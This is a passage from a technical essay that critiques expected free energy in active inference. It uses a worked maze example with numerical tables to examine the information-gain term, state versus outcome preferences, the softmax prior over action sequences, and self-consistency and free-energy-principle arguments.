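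A linear Gaussian model has no equivalent of the maze's cue place, since no state gives clearer outcomes than any other. Koudahl and colleagues conclude that minimising G does not lead to exploration in these models.

The reported results support a narrower claim. In one experiment, the agent starts at an estimated position of (1, 1) and prefers outcomes around (3, 3). It can multiply its position by 1, 2, 3 or 4, which also multiplies its uncertainty about it.

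| Position multiplied by | Expected negative log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.27 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2.84 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 5.27 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 2.84 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 6.60 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 2.84 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 9.27 | 2.89 | 3.54 | 2.84 | 6.38 |

Multiplying by 3 would put the agent's estimate exactly on the goal, but it spreads the predicted outcomes too widely and scores worse than multiplying by 2. Multiplying by 1 and by 2 tie on expected negative log preference, so the agent chooses 2 because of the difference in information gain. Koudahl and colleagues acknowledge that their result appears only when G is written as risk plus ambiguity. They have proved that G adds nothing to KL control in these models, but KL control itself gives some credit for uncertain predictions, up to the spread of the preferred distribution.

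In one common case, the information term has no influence on which action is chosen. Many controllers act by adding a fixed push to the state. Koudahl and colleagues find that the information gain then depends on how variable the push is, not on its size. It is 1.386 nats whether the average push is 1 or 10. If all available pushes are equally variable, every action has the same information gain.

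### Learning about the model itself

So far the animal has been uncertain about the state of the maze but has known its rules, such as the 0.9. An animal that doesn't know the rules can learn about them too. *Planning and navigation as active inference* (2018) adds a term for this, called novelty:

novelty = average of [ln Q(A | s, o, π) − ln Q(A)]

A stands for the fixed probabilities that link states to outcomes, and Q(A) is the agent's current belief about them. Novelty is the information the agent expects to gain about A, while the information gain in the maze was about s. Both enter G with a minus sign. Papers that include both call the gain about states "salience".

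Suppose the sign has pointed left, but the animal isn't sure whether the correct arm provides food with probability 0.9 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. It then expects food with probability 0.7, a prediction with an entropy of 0.611 nats. If it knew the true probability, its remaining uncertainty would average 0.509 nats. The difference, 0.102 nats, is the novelty of entering the left arm. The salience is zero because the animal already knows which arm is correct. Later visits teach the animal less on average, so novelty fades.

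Da Costa and colleagues include A in their definition of G by treating it as an unknown, like the state. Salience and novelty lead to different behaviour. Salience favours finding out the current state, for example by reading a sign whose meaning the animal knows, and the animal may have to read it again whenever the food moves. Novelty favours trying actions whose consequences the animal doesn't know.

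### The step from F to G

The formula for G closely resembles the one for variational free energy. For comparison, we can write the preferred distribution over outcomes and the belief each outcome would lead to as one joint distribution, C(o, s) = C(o) Q(s | o, π):

F = Σ Q(s) [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

G(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ln Q(s | π) − ln C(o, s)]

| | Variational free energy, F | Expected free energy, G |
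|---|---|---|
| Outcome | the one the agent has observed | averaged over those it predicts under π |
| Belief in the first logarithm | belief after the outcome | prediction before the outcome |
| Distribution in the second logarithm | generative model | preferred outcomes, with the belief each would lead to |
| What the agent varies | its belief | its actions |

Planning requires the averaging and the preferences, but not the change in the first logarithm. In F, Q(s) approximates the posterior, so the corresponding belief in G would be Q(s | o, π), but the definition uses Q(s | π). *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (2016) explicitly describes G as the free energy of current beliefs about future states, not of future beliefs.

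The information gain comes entirely from this change. If we put Q(s | o, π) in the first logarithm, it cancels against the same belief inside C(o, s), and only the expected negative log preference remains. All the options in the maze would then score 3.141, and the animal would have no reason to read the sign. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in G by construction and does not come from variational inference. This also affects whether G bounds log model evidence.

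### Preferring states or preferring outcomes

The animal in the maze has preferences over what it observes. One could instead give it preferences over hidden states, such as being in the correct arm whether or not food appears. Da Costa and colleagues define G this way. With C(s) for the preferred distribution over states,

G(π) = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)]

The version of G that uses risk over states is closer in form to F. Risk over states takes the place of complexity, and ambiguity is the negative of accuracy, averaged over predicted outcomes. Ambiguity is the same in both versions of G, so any difference between them comes from risk.

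The two versions can lead to different actions even when their preferences are consistent. Suppose the animal's preferred distribution over states gives 0.70 to the correct arm, 0.02 to the wrong arm, 0.24 to the cue place and 0.04 to the start, each split equally between the two possible locations of the food. Passing these through the likelihood gives matching preferences over outcomes of 0.632 for food, 0.088 for no food, 0.12 for each sign and 0.04 for the blank.

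| Option | G with preferences over states | G with preferences over outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue place | 1.427 | 1.427 |
| Enter either arm | 2.459 | 1.077 |
| Stay | 3.219 | 3.219 |

The animal reads the sign if its preferences are over states, but enters an arm if they are over outcomes. Entering an arm carries a 50% chance of being in the wrong one, a state with a preferred probability of only 0.02. Finding no food has a higher preferred probability because it sometimes happens in the correct arm too.

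The state version can also remove the incentive to seek information. Suppose the animal likes the cue place exactly as much as the start. Walking to the sign doesn't move the food, so the animal's predictions about the food are 50/50 in both cases, and neither place is ambiguous. The two options therefore get the same score. In terms of outcomes, liking the two places equally means preferring the blank twice as strongly as either sign, which exactly cancels the 0.693 nats the animal would gain by reading a sign.

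In an appendix, Millidge and colleagues call the two versions mathematically equivalent, although they mention that moving from desired outcomes to desired states might change behaviour. Their derivation starts from risk over states and ends with expected negative log preference minus information gain. In between, they replace C(s | o), the belief about the state that the animal would hold after an outcome if its prior were its preferences, with its actual belief, Q(s | o, π).

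These are equal only if the animal already predicts the states it prefers, in which case it has no need to plan. This follows from a proposition that Champion and colleagues prove about a similar step in an earlier derivation by Parr and Friston. By Bayes' rule, if two agents share a likelihood and reach the same posterior from the same outcome, they must have started with the same prior. If the animal's predictions and preferences differ, the substitution is invalid, and the state version exceeds the outcome version by the average divergence between the two posteriors, which is 1.383 nats in the table for entering an arm.

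### Four formulas and one name

Champion and colleagues count four formulas for expected free energy in the literature:

- risk over outcomes plus ambiguity
- expected negative log preference minus information gain
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- the expected negative log of the joint preferred distribution over outcomes and states, minus the entropy of the predicted states

The first two formulations are always equal, by the algebra that gave the two splits. If preferences and predictions share a likelihood, the last two are equal to each other and never lower than the first two. Champion and colleagues ask whether one of the four could serve as the definition from which the others follow.

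The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston justifies risk over states plus ambiguity by deriving it from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some point in the future. But if this formula is the definition of expected free energy, the two formulas based on outcomes are only lower bounds on it, and an agent can reduce a lower bound without reducing expected free energy itself.

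If expected free energy is defined as risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, the two formulas based on states are upper bounds on it. Minimising an upper bound need not minimise the quantity it bounds. In the table above, the cue place minimises the upper bound, but entering an arm minimises the quantity itself. Champion and colleagues assume that minimising one minimises the other when they say that all four formulas can be recovered from this definition. They also know of no derivation of the definition from first principles, so the case for it is that its terms seem sensible.

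The shared likelihood also restricts which preferences an agent can have. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two outcomes, where the first state produces the first outcome with probability 0.6 and the second state produces it with probability 0.4. Suppose an agent prefers the first outcome with probability 0.8. No mixture of the two states produces that outcome more than 60% of the time, so solving for the preferred distribution over states gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities.

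The food example breaks the same rule. The animal's preferred distribution makes food about 400 times as probable as no food, but even the correct arm gives food only nine times as often as no food. Matching preferences over states would have to give the wrong arm a probability of −0.106, so no such preferences exist, and the justification for the state version does not apply to this animal. The G values of 2.448, 2.773 and 3.141 are still valid scores because they use only preferences over outcomes.

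Champion and colleagues stress that working programs can use either version. They consider preferences over states safer, because these always imply valid preferences over outcomes. But specifying them may not be possible, for example when a neural network learns its own hidden states and nobody can tell which of them to prefer. The four formulas agree when each state always produces its own distinct outcome, but then there is no ambiguity, and the agent can read the state directly from what it observes.

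## How the score becomes a prior over action sequences

The animal in the maze has a score for each of its options. Active inference turns these scores into a prior belief about which option the animal will carry out, and the animal then acts on that belief. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes using G to set the prior as one of the theory's key moves. Why the score should be G is a separate question.

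### One decision cycle

An agent that plans in this way repeats six steps:

1. It infers the present state from the outcomes so far, by lowering F.
2. For each action sequence π, it predicts the states and outcomes that would follow.
3. It computes G(π) from these predictions and its preferred distribution.
4. It forms a prior over the sequences, in which a lower G means a higher probability.
5. It combines this prior with F(π), which measures how badly each sequence accounts for the outcomes so far.
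6. It performs an action, observes the outcome and goes back to the first step.

The prior in step 4 is a softmax:

P(π) = E(π) exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ E(π) exp(−γ G(π))

Here γ is the precision, and E(π) is the habit term, a sequence's baseline probability regardless of its consequences. If E is the same for every sequence, it cancels. The prior falls exponentially as G rises, although *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a software library for simulating such agents, calls it "inversely proportional" to G.

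The table shows the prior for the animal in the maze, calculated without a habit term, before it reads the sign and after it sees the sign point left.

| Option | G before | γ = 1 | γ = 4 | G after | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue place | 2.448 | 0.340 | 0.622 | 3.141 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Enter the left arm | 2.773 | 0.245 | 0.169 | 0.741 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Enter the right arm | 2.773 | 0.245 | 0.169 | 5.541 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
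| Stay | 3.141 | 0.170 | 0.039 | 3.141 | 0.076 | 0.000 |

Step 5 follows from minimising a free energy that covers beliefs about sequences as well as states:

Σ Q(π) F(π) + KL[Q(π) ‖ P(π)]

The first term is lowest when Q favours the sequences that best explain the outcomes, and the second is lowest when Q stays at the prior. The best compromise is

Q(π) = P(π) exp(−F(π)) / Σ P(π) exp(−F(π))

This is Bayes' rule with exp(−F(π)) in place of the probability of the outcomes under π. The two are equal when the agent's beliefs about states are exact.

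Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that using both F and G does not count the same thing twice, because G supplies a prior belief about which sequences the agent will pursue and F supplies the evidence. In the maze, F makes no difference because the animal has not started on any of the four options. Its past outcomes are therefore equally probable under all of them, and the posterior equals the prior.

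The agent can choose an action from the posterior in several ways. It can draw a sequence at random according to the probabilities, or take the most probable one. It can also add up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same action and choose the action with the largest total. The last two methods can give different actions. If one sequence has a probability of 0.4 and begins with the left arm, while two others have 0.3 each and begin with the cue place, taking the most probable sequence sends the agent to the left arm, but adding up the probabilities sends it to the cue place, which has a total of 0.6.

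### Precision and habit

If there is no habit term and F is the same for every option, raising the precision γ makes the animal choose more consistently but never changes how it ranks its options, because γ multiplies preferences and information gain alike. Strengthening the preferences can change the ranking, so that the animal enters an arm when it would otherwise have read the sign. According to *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, most artificial intelligence applications fix γ at 1. Heins and colleagues' library sets it to 16 by default, and at that value the animal visits the cue place with probability 0.989.

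In models of the brain, the agent usually infers γ. Some neuroscientists identify γ with the action of dopamine, a hypothesis meant to unite the older ideas that dopamine signals errors in predicted reward and that it makes stimuli attractive. In Sajid and colleagues' update rule, 1/γ changes by the average G under the posterior minus the average G under the prior. Suppose γ is 1 and the average G is 0.2 nats lower under the posterior because the outcomes so far favour the better sequences. The first update then lowers 1/γ to 0.8, which raises γ to 1.25. The agent becomes more confident in its planning when the evidence suggests that it is already following a good plan. If F is the same for every sequence, the rule does not change γ.

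A habit can override the scores. Suppose the animal's habit gives the right arm a baseline probability of 0.7 and each other option 0.1. Before it reads the sign, at a precision of 1, the animal enters the right arm with probability 0.695 and visits the cue place with probability 0.137. The habit makes the right arm seven times as likely as the cue place, an advantage of ln 7 = 1.946 nats, while the cue place is better by only 0.325 nats of G. The right arm therefore stays more probable than the cue place until the precision γ reaches about 6. Once the sign has pointed left, the left arm is better by 4.8 nats, and the animal goes there with probability 0.807 even at a precision of 1.

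### Longer sequences

So far the animal has looked one step ahead. With four possible actions, there are 16 sequences of two steps and more than a million of ten, and the agent has to score each of them. Sajid and colleagues describe an agent that stops evaluating a sequence once it is far less plausible than the current best. This saves work later on, but the agent still has to start with the full list.

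In *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) describe an agent that draws a complete new action sequence at every step, carries out the first action and discards the rest.

A common shortcut is to score each future step separately and add up the results, but this can count the same information twice. Reading the sign on both steps scores 2 × 2.448 = 4.896, the lowest of all 16 two-step sequences in the maze, although the animal learns nothing from the second reading. If we score the sequence as a whole, the information counts once and G is 5.590, the same as for every other sequence that includes the sign. The error is harmless in this maze because the animal replans after the first reading and no longer expects to gain anything from a second. Even with correct scoring, no fixed sequence can include the instruction "go where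 the sign points", and this limitation matters more when the world is unpredictable.

### A prediction that the agent makes true

Writers on active inference often call the sequences with low G the most "plausible" ones, and they mean this literally. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) treats action sequences as random variables, like the location of the food, and describes planning as inferring which sequence the agent is pursuing. The generative model in *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2018) produces outcomes by first drawing an action sequence from a softmax function of G. The animal's model of the world therefore includes the assumption that the animal itself tends to do whatever has the lowest expected free energy.

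The animal then has to make the prediction true. Kenny explains that actions come down to reflexes, which contract muscles or release hormones until the body's sensations match the predicted ones. On this account, if the animal predicts the feeling of walking to the cue place, its reflexes produce the walk without a separate command to move.

Whether the probabilities are good forecasts depends on how the agent chooses. If the animal draws its action from the prior at a precision of 1, it will visit the cue place in about 340 of 1,000 identical trials, as predicted. By default, agents in Heins and colleagues' library always take the most probable action. With γ at 1, such an animal would give the cue place a probability of 0.34 but go there in all 1,000 trials. It would badly mispredict its own behavior, though the action it rated most probable would still be the right one. At the library's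 default precision of 16, the mismatch nearly disappears.

### A prior that changes with every observation

Observations can change the prior over action sequences itself, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference one fixes the prior before seeing the data, which then change the posterior through the likelihood. When the sign points left, the probability of the left arm rises from 0.245 to 0.841 at a precision of 1. The likelihood contributes nothing to this rise, because the sign is not evidence that the animal is already heading to the left arm. The animal recomputes G from its new beliefs about the food, which gives it a new prior. Sajid and colleagues call this an "unusual feature", rare in Bayesian accounts.

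*Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* calls the prior "empirical" because it depends on observations. The term normally refers to a prior that depends on another unknown quantity in the model, as when the probability of tomorrow's weather depends on today's. Here the prior depends on the agent's *beliefs* about an unknown quantity. The animal has a reason to read the sign only because its prior depends on how uncertain it is about the food's location. If the prior depended instead on where the food actually was, the animal would expect to go to the arm containing the food with probability 0.841. Averaging over the two possible locations gives each arm 0.424 and the cue place only 0.076, so the animal would rarely read the sign.

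This is consistent with the rules of probability. The animal's beliefs depend on its past outcomes, so we can describe the prior as the probability of each sequence given those outcomes. It is "prior" only to evidence about which sequence the animal is following. The name can mislead readers who expect a prior to be what the animal believed before observing anything.

The prior is also the only place where preferences enter. As Heins and colleagues explain, the agent uses the preferred distribution only when it evaluates its action sequences. The animal infers the present state from the likelihood and its previous beliefs, so a hungry animal that knows what it has done does not see food merely because it wants some. If we replaced the prior with a flat one, the animal would perceive the maze as before, but it would choose each option with probability 0.25, whatever its preferences.

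### Agents that do not observe their own actions

The posterior over sequences matters more when an agent does not know what it has done. In many theories of movement, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy. Some active inference researchers deny this and hold that the brain has to infer its own actions from their sensory effects. Heins and colleagues' library gives the agent perfect knowledge of its last action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents with others that lack this knowledge.

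Suppose the animal in the maze loses track of its first move and then finds food. Food never appears at the cue place or the start, so F is infinite for any sequence that began with going to the cue place or staying. Each arm provides food with probability 0.5, given what the animal knew at the time, so F is 0.693 for both. If the food looks and smells the same in both arms, the animal can conclude that it entered an arm but not which one. If it also has the habit of going right described above, and its prospects in the two arms are equally good, it gives the right arm a probability of 0.875. The animal therefore infers its own actions from evidence in the same way it infers anything else, using its habits as background knowledge about what it usually does.

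Preferences can also affect this inference, by leading the animal to believe that it is where it would like to be. Suppose the sign has pointed left and the animal has entered an arm but hasn't yet looked for food. Its outcomes so far fit both arms equally well. Looking for food has a G of 0.741 in the left arm and 5.541 in the right, so at a precision of 1 the animal becomes 99.2% sure that it is in the left arm. If it chose the arm by the same softmax, this confidence is justified, because it would have gone left about 120 times as often as right. But if an experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which arm to put it in, it would be just as confident and would be wrong half the time.

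The 2025 experiments used two small mazes. In the first, ten agents that knew their past actions and ten that did not had to reach the left arm of a T-shaped maze. Each agent had 100 episodes of four steps, with 64 action sequences to consider, and did not know at the start where each action would lead. The agents that knew their past actions all reached the goal from the 33rd episode onwards, apart from a few lapses. The others did so from the 36th and made slightly more mistakes overall. At the end of an episode, the agents that did not know their past actions generally had the lowest F for the sequence they had performed, as expected if F is evidence about which actions they took. For the agents that knew their actions, F was the same for all 64 sequences.

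The second maze was a grid of nine squares with 256 sequences, six of which were optimal. All agents, whether or not they knew their actions, reached the goal at around episode 37. Success later fell below 50% in some episodes, with the deeper drops among agents that did not know their actions. Both kinds of agent sometimes gave a poor sequence a higher probability than a good one. At the first step, G differed little between good and bad sequences, and the researchers credit F with identifying the optimal ones. F could distinguish sequences before the agent had moved because it depends on beliefs about future states as well as on how well each sequence explains the past. It was lower for sequences whose consequences the agent could predict more confidently.

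The researchers conclude that agents can perform as well as better-informed ones despite a severe disadvantage. The tasks reduced that disadvantage, because every agent could see which square it was on. Once an agent has learned where each move leads, the squares it has visited largely reveal the moves it made. An animal that had to infer both its position and its actions from ambiguous sensations would have a harder problem. The agent also needs more computation, because it must maintain separate beliefs about the past for every sequence. With 256 sequences, it does roughly 256 times as much updating as it would with a single known history.

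### Utility and a choice rule

A decision theorist could describe the animal without mentioning a prior, by assigning a utility to each option and applying a choice rule that turns utilities into choice probabilities. The softmax is a common choice rule for people and animals that usually, but not always, take the best option. If each option's utility is −G and γ is unchanged, the softmax gives the same probabilities as the table.

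Some differences between active inference and ordinary utility theory come from G itself, such as its bonus for information. But one can add such a bonus to a utility function without having the agent predict its own actions. Sajid and colleagues grant that we could read a reward function as a log preference, or the reverse, although they stress that matching a preferred distribution differs from maximising reward. Kiefer says that in computer models the preferred distribution works much like a reward function chosen by the researcher. Kenny's statement that active inference explains action without goals, rewards or utilities is therefore truer of its vocabulary than of its calculations.

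Van Oostrum and colleagues show that a prior over action sequences adds little in the standard case, where the agent knows its past actions, has no habits and has a fixed precision. Their generative model specifies the probability of states and outcomes given the agent's actions, but assigns no probability to the actions. The agent instead draws a sequence from the softmax of −G, which produces the same behaviour as using that softmax as a prior.

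An agent that is unsure what it has done can use the prior to help infer its last move as well as to guide its next one. A utility maximiser could make the same inference if it had a separate model of its own habits and choices, so even here an observer could not tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Active inference adds a hypothesis about mechanism, that a single set of beliefs both predicts and produces movement. Testing it requires evidence about how brains control muscles and whether they keep copies of their commands, which a simulated maze cannot provide.

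## Two arguments that the prior must take this form

So far, expected free energy has been one of many ways to score action sequences. An animal could also base its prior on habit, on its chances of finding food, or on the distance to the nearest predator. Two arguments in the active inference literature are meant to rule out such alternatives. The first is that a creature that minimises free energy would contradict itself if it expected to do anything else. The second derives the prior from the physics of systems that persist.

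### The self-consistency argument

Parr and Friston ask where an agent's prior beliefs about its own actions come from. They answer with a reductio ad absurdum, a proof that draws a contradiction from the denial of its conclusion. Millidge and colleagues trace the argument back to the 2015 paper that set out G. Its premises are:

1. The creature minimises free energy.
2. It acts so as to make its prior beliefs about its own actions come true.
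3. If it lacked the prior belief that it selects sequences that minimise free energy, it would infer that it was pursuing other sequences, and so would pursue them.
4. A creature that pursued other sequences would not minimise free energy.

A creature without the belief would therefore both minimise free energy and fail to minimise it. So it must have the belief.

The claim that creatures minimise free energy rests on the argument from persistence, which concerns the long-run average of surprise. An animal can keep that average low while making some poor choices, so it can occasionally pursue a poor action sequence without contradiction. At most, it follows that the animal usually expects to pursue good ones.

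The premise that actions make prior beliefs come true is active inference's own hypothesis about movement, and some animals may not work that way. Woodlice walk faster in dry air and slower in damp air, so they end up in damp places, where they survive. A woodlouse can do this without beliefs about which sequence of actions it will carry out. We could still describe it as if it expected to go where the air is damp. But if the conclusion is only that surviving creatures behave as if they had the prior, it redescribes their behaviour without showing what they believe.

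The third premise moves from lacking a belief to acting against it. An animal in the maze with a flat prior doesn't believe that it will select the best option, but it still visits the cue place a quarter of the time. An animal born with a strong habit of visiting the cue place would nearly always choose the action that scores best on G, without any belief about free energy. A defender can reply that the habit would fail as soon as someone moved the sign, and that an animal in a changing world needs a prior that changes with its circumstances. This seems right, but it shows only that the animal's probabilities have to follow the score, not that the animal has to believe anything about the score.

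The argument also doesn't lead to the softmax. If a creature must expect to select the sequence with the lowest free energy, that sequence should have a probability of 1. At a precision of 1, an animal that draws its actions from the softmax prior fails to choose the cue place, its best option, 66% of the time, so it does not minimise free energy by the argument's own standard. Millidge and colleagues show that the softmax can arise if the quantity the agent minimises also falls as the agent becomes more uncertain about its own sequence. The best distribution over sequences is then an exponential function of −G, but the derivation starts with G already included.

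### Two meanings of "free energy"

The larger problem is that "free energy" is ambiguous. In Parr and Friston's wording, the creature needs the prior belief that it selects policies that minimise "(expected) free energy". This can mean either F, the free energy that the persistence argument is about, or G, the expected free energy that the conclusion requires.

The contradiction disappears if we read the argument as being about F throughout. F measures how badly an outcome fits the animal's own model, which includes the prior over action sequences. Suppose an animal gives staying at the start a prior probability of 0.97 and each of the other three options 0.01, and draws its action from this prior. It nearly always stays and sees the blank it predicted. By the standard of F, it does much better than an animal that draws its action from the softmax of −G at a precision of 1. If their inferences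 are exact, F equals surprise, and the next outcome has an average surprise of 0.17 nats for the first animal and 1.59 nats for the second, because the second animal's model spreads its predictions over signs, food, no food and the blank.

It also gets less food, but this doesn't affect its F, because the preferred distribution enters only through G. Measuring surprise by the preferred distribution instead wouldn't favour reading the sign either, because all the options in the maze tie by that measure.

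The argument is valid if "free energy" means G in every premise. But then the first premise is that creatures minimise expected free energy, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Champion and colleagues write that the older literature posited a correspondence between the two quantities, but that researchers now recognise them as very different. The papers they cite on this difference include one from 2023 by Friston and colleagues.

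### Other self-consistent creatures

The same argument works with almost any quantity in place of "free energy". For example, if a creature minimises its distance from the sea and its actions fulfil its expectations, it must expect to walk towards the sea. The table shows three animals in the maze, each with a softmax prior based on a different quantity, with a precision of 1.

| Quantity the animal minimises | Visit the cue place | Enter each arm | Stay |
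|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.340 | 0.245 | 0.170 |
| Risk alone | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Expected negative log preference alone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

All three animals are equally consistent, because each expects to do what it tends to do, but only the first prefers the sign to the arms.

Millidge and colleagues likewise point out that the argument requires a definite notion of the free energy of a future that depends on one's actions, and that writers have implicitly assumed that G is that notion. They propose a different extension of F, which penalises information gain, and the same reductio could justify the prior of an agent that minimised it. Kenny derives both perception and action from a single KL divergence, without using expected free energy.

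### A prior with only complexity in it

Parr and Friston's own algebra shows how far one can get without assuming G. They look for the prior by asking what the posterior over action sequences would be before any outcome has arrived. F then contains only the complexity of beliefs about future states, so, with P(π) as a fixed baseline probability,

prior probability of π ∝ P(π) exp(−future complexity of π)

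In the maze, complexity is zero for every option, so a flat baseline stays flat. When complexities differ, the prior can favour a useless action. Suppose the animal can press a lever that hides the food again at random. If it leaves the lever alone, the food stays in the same arm with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. To save computation, the animal treats the food's present and next locations as independent, and considers both arms equally likely each time. If it presses the lever, this belief matches the model, and complexity is zero. If it doesn't, the next location depends heavily on the present one in the model, but the animal's belief ignores this, and complexity is 0.511 nats. This difference alone leads the prior to give pressing the lever a probability of 0.625, although pressing it neither produces food nor tells the animal anything.

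Because this prior takes no account of future outcomes, Parr and Friston write that "we can assume" agents select the sequence they expect to lead to the lowest free energy. They then replace the complexity term with −G, using the symbol for a definition, and give the reductio as their motivation. So they don't derive G algebraically, and the reductio works only if we have already accepted G as the free energy of the future.

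The same paper weakens the claim that this is the only tenable prior. Parr and Friston describe an agent that minimises a "generalised" free energy, which treats future outcomes as unknowns to infer. They say this agent needs no special prior belief that it will minimise free energy.

### What a steady state gives

The physical argument starts by assuming that a system exists. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) presents the principle as an account of what things must do if they exist, unlike many theories in biology, which try to explain what things must do in order to exist.

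Friston worked out this approach at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). A "particle" can be anything with a boundary, from a droplet to a person. Friston divides the world into the particle's internal states, the external states, and a boundary between them called a Markov blanket, through which all their interactions pass. The blanket consists of sensory states, which carry influences inwards, and active states, which carry them outwards. In Da Costa and colleagues' example of a bacillus, the membrane provides the sensory states and the internal filaments provide the active ones. Friston also assumes that the whole system has a steady state.

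These assumptions lead most directly to variational free energy (F). *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) shows that, at steady state, the average active state for a given sensory state minimises F. In one simulation, a system with six variables started from an improbable sensation and returned indirectly towards its usual states, though its average F did not fall at every step. Such a system responds to its present sensation and doesn't compare sequences of future actions, so it doesn't need a prior over them.

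G enters when the system has not yet reached its steady state. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) reconstructs this step by taking the formula for F and replacing the approximate posterior with the system's predicted distribution, and the generative model with the steady-state distribution. The result, G, is an upper bound on surprise that equals surprise only once the system has reached steady state. Until then, the system moves towards lower surprise, so we can interpret it as approximately minimising G.

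This result describes how one system changes over time, whereas a prior over action sequences has to compare several courses of action at a single moment. A ball loses height as it rolls downhill, but this doesn't show that its path was chosen from several or that it was the steepest. The derivation also takes the steady-state distribution as given and uses it in place of the preferred distribution, so it assumes that a system prefers the states it usually occupies.

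### From a steady state to a prior

Da Costa and colleagues come closer to deriving the prior itself. They assume that the agent will reach its preferred distribution over states, given enough time, and ask which probabilities over action sequences would make this happen. They find a family of answers in which the score is risk over states plus ambiguity multiplied by a weight β. G is the member with β equal to 1. In the main text of the published paper, they say that the most likely courses of action minimise expected free energy "or a variant thereof".

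We can see what the weight does by working out the averages. Let Q(π) be the agent's probability for each sequence, and suppose that its predicted final states, averaged over all sequences, match the preferred distribution C(s). Average risk then equals the information that the final state gives about which sequence the agent followed. It follows that

average of −ln Q(π) = average risk + average uncertainty about π once we know the final state

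The second term on the right concerns actions, whereas ambiguity concerns outcomes. To write this term as β times the average ambiguity, β must be the uncertainty about the action sequence divided by the uncertainty about the outcome, both measured with the final state known. β equals 1 only if these two uncertainties are equal.

Suppose an animal prefers to be in a bright room with probability 0.8 and in a dim room with probability 0.2. It always sees the same thing in the bright room, but in the dim room it sees one of two things, each half the time, so the ambiguity there is 0.693 nats. One route leads to the bright room and has a G of 0.223. Every route to the dim room has a G of 1.609 + 0.693 = 2.303. The table shows the results when the animal draws its route from the softmax of −G at a precision of 1.

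| Routes to the dim room | β needed to match preferences | Probability of the dim room under G | Preferred probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 0.273 | 0.2 |

The prior based on G produces the preferred distribution only when there are exactly two routes, because two equally likely routes are as uncertain as two equally likely sights. With one route, the right weight is zero, so the animal should score routes by risk alone. Adding a third corridor would change the weight again, even though what the animal sees and wants would stay the same.

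A steady state also doesn't determine the probability of each action sequence. If three routes lead to the dim room, the animal could divide the 0.2 probability equally among them or put all of it on one, and it would be in the dim room 20% of the time either way. Da Costa and colleagues describe the softmax of −G as the one canonical member of the family, but the requirement that the agent reach its preferences does not single it out.

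Millidge and colleagues raise a different objection. Deriving G as a special case of the weighted score, which they call a Gibbs free energy, doesn't justify G unless the weighted score is itself justified. Here the justification is that the agent reaches its preferred distribution, so the derivation doesn't show what the prior should be for an agent that can't reach it or hasn't yet.

### Animals with memories

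Several physicists and mathematicians have questioned the earlier steps of the physical argument. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines the claim that the internal states of any system with a Markov blanket appear to carry out Bayesian inference about the outside world. This claim matters for G because the formula contains the agent's beliefs about external states, so the physical argument works only if something in the system represents those beliefs.

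Biehl and colleagues show that the literature uses two definitions of a Markov blanket. The first requires that internal and external states don't directly influence each other, and the second requires that they be statistically independent given the blanket's present state. Biehl and colleagues construct systems that meet each condition without the other.

Suppose the animal in the maze has read the sign, walked back to the start and now sees only a blank. The food doesn't directly affect its brain, so it has a blanket in the first sense. But its memory of the sign is correlated with where the food is, and what it now sees doesn't account for this correlation, so it has no blanket in the second sense. An animal reads a sign in order to know something later that it can't see at the time, so the second definition excludes the behaviour that G is supposed to explain.

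Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample to the original proof that one can rewrite a system's motion as a descent on F. They show that even where the rewriting works, the "beliefs" it assigns to the internal states can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. The proof also needs extra assumptions to justify dropping some terms that represent circulating motion. One later paper states such assumptions, but Biehl and colleagues show that in its systems, sensory states can't directly influence internal ones and active states can't directly influence external ones, so it is doubtful that the names "sensory" and "active" fit.

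Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in 2021, treating the criticisms as observations about an early formulation of the principle. Biehl and colleagues had said that newer versions make a different proposal, which their counterexamples don't refute. In the newer versions, the system's belief depends on its *most likely* internal state, given the present state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues point out that such a belief can't contain any information about the outside world that the blanket lacks. For the animal back at the start, this means averaging over animals that saw the sign point left and animals that saw it point right. We would therefore attribute a 50/50 belief to it, although it knows where the food is. If we computed G from this belief, we would predict that the animal goes to read the sign again.

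Miguel Aguilera and colleagues raise a related objection in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). They study simple linear systems, where the assumptions can be checked directly, and find that the required conditions hold only in a narrow range of cases. These cases lack the asymmetry between perceiving and acting expected in living things. They also find that a central step treats the motion of a system's average state as the average of the system's motions. The two can differ when behaviour depends on history. For example, if half the animals at the start remember a sign pointing left and half remember one pointing right, their average movement is straight ahead, although no animal moves that way.

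Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the critique's calculations but deny that these undermine the principle. They agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but argue that the critique misreads the relation between surprise and free energy, especially at their minima. This exchange is about F, so even if Ramstead and Sakthivadivel are right, one still needs an argument from F to G.

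None of these objections affects an agent programmed to minimise G in simulation. Biehl and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not apply to such models, because the models assume what the physical argument tries to derive.

### Paths without noise

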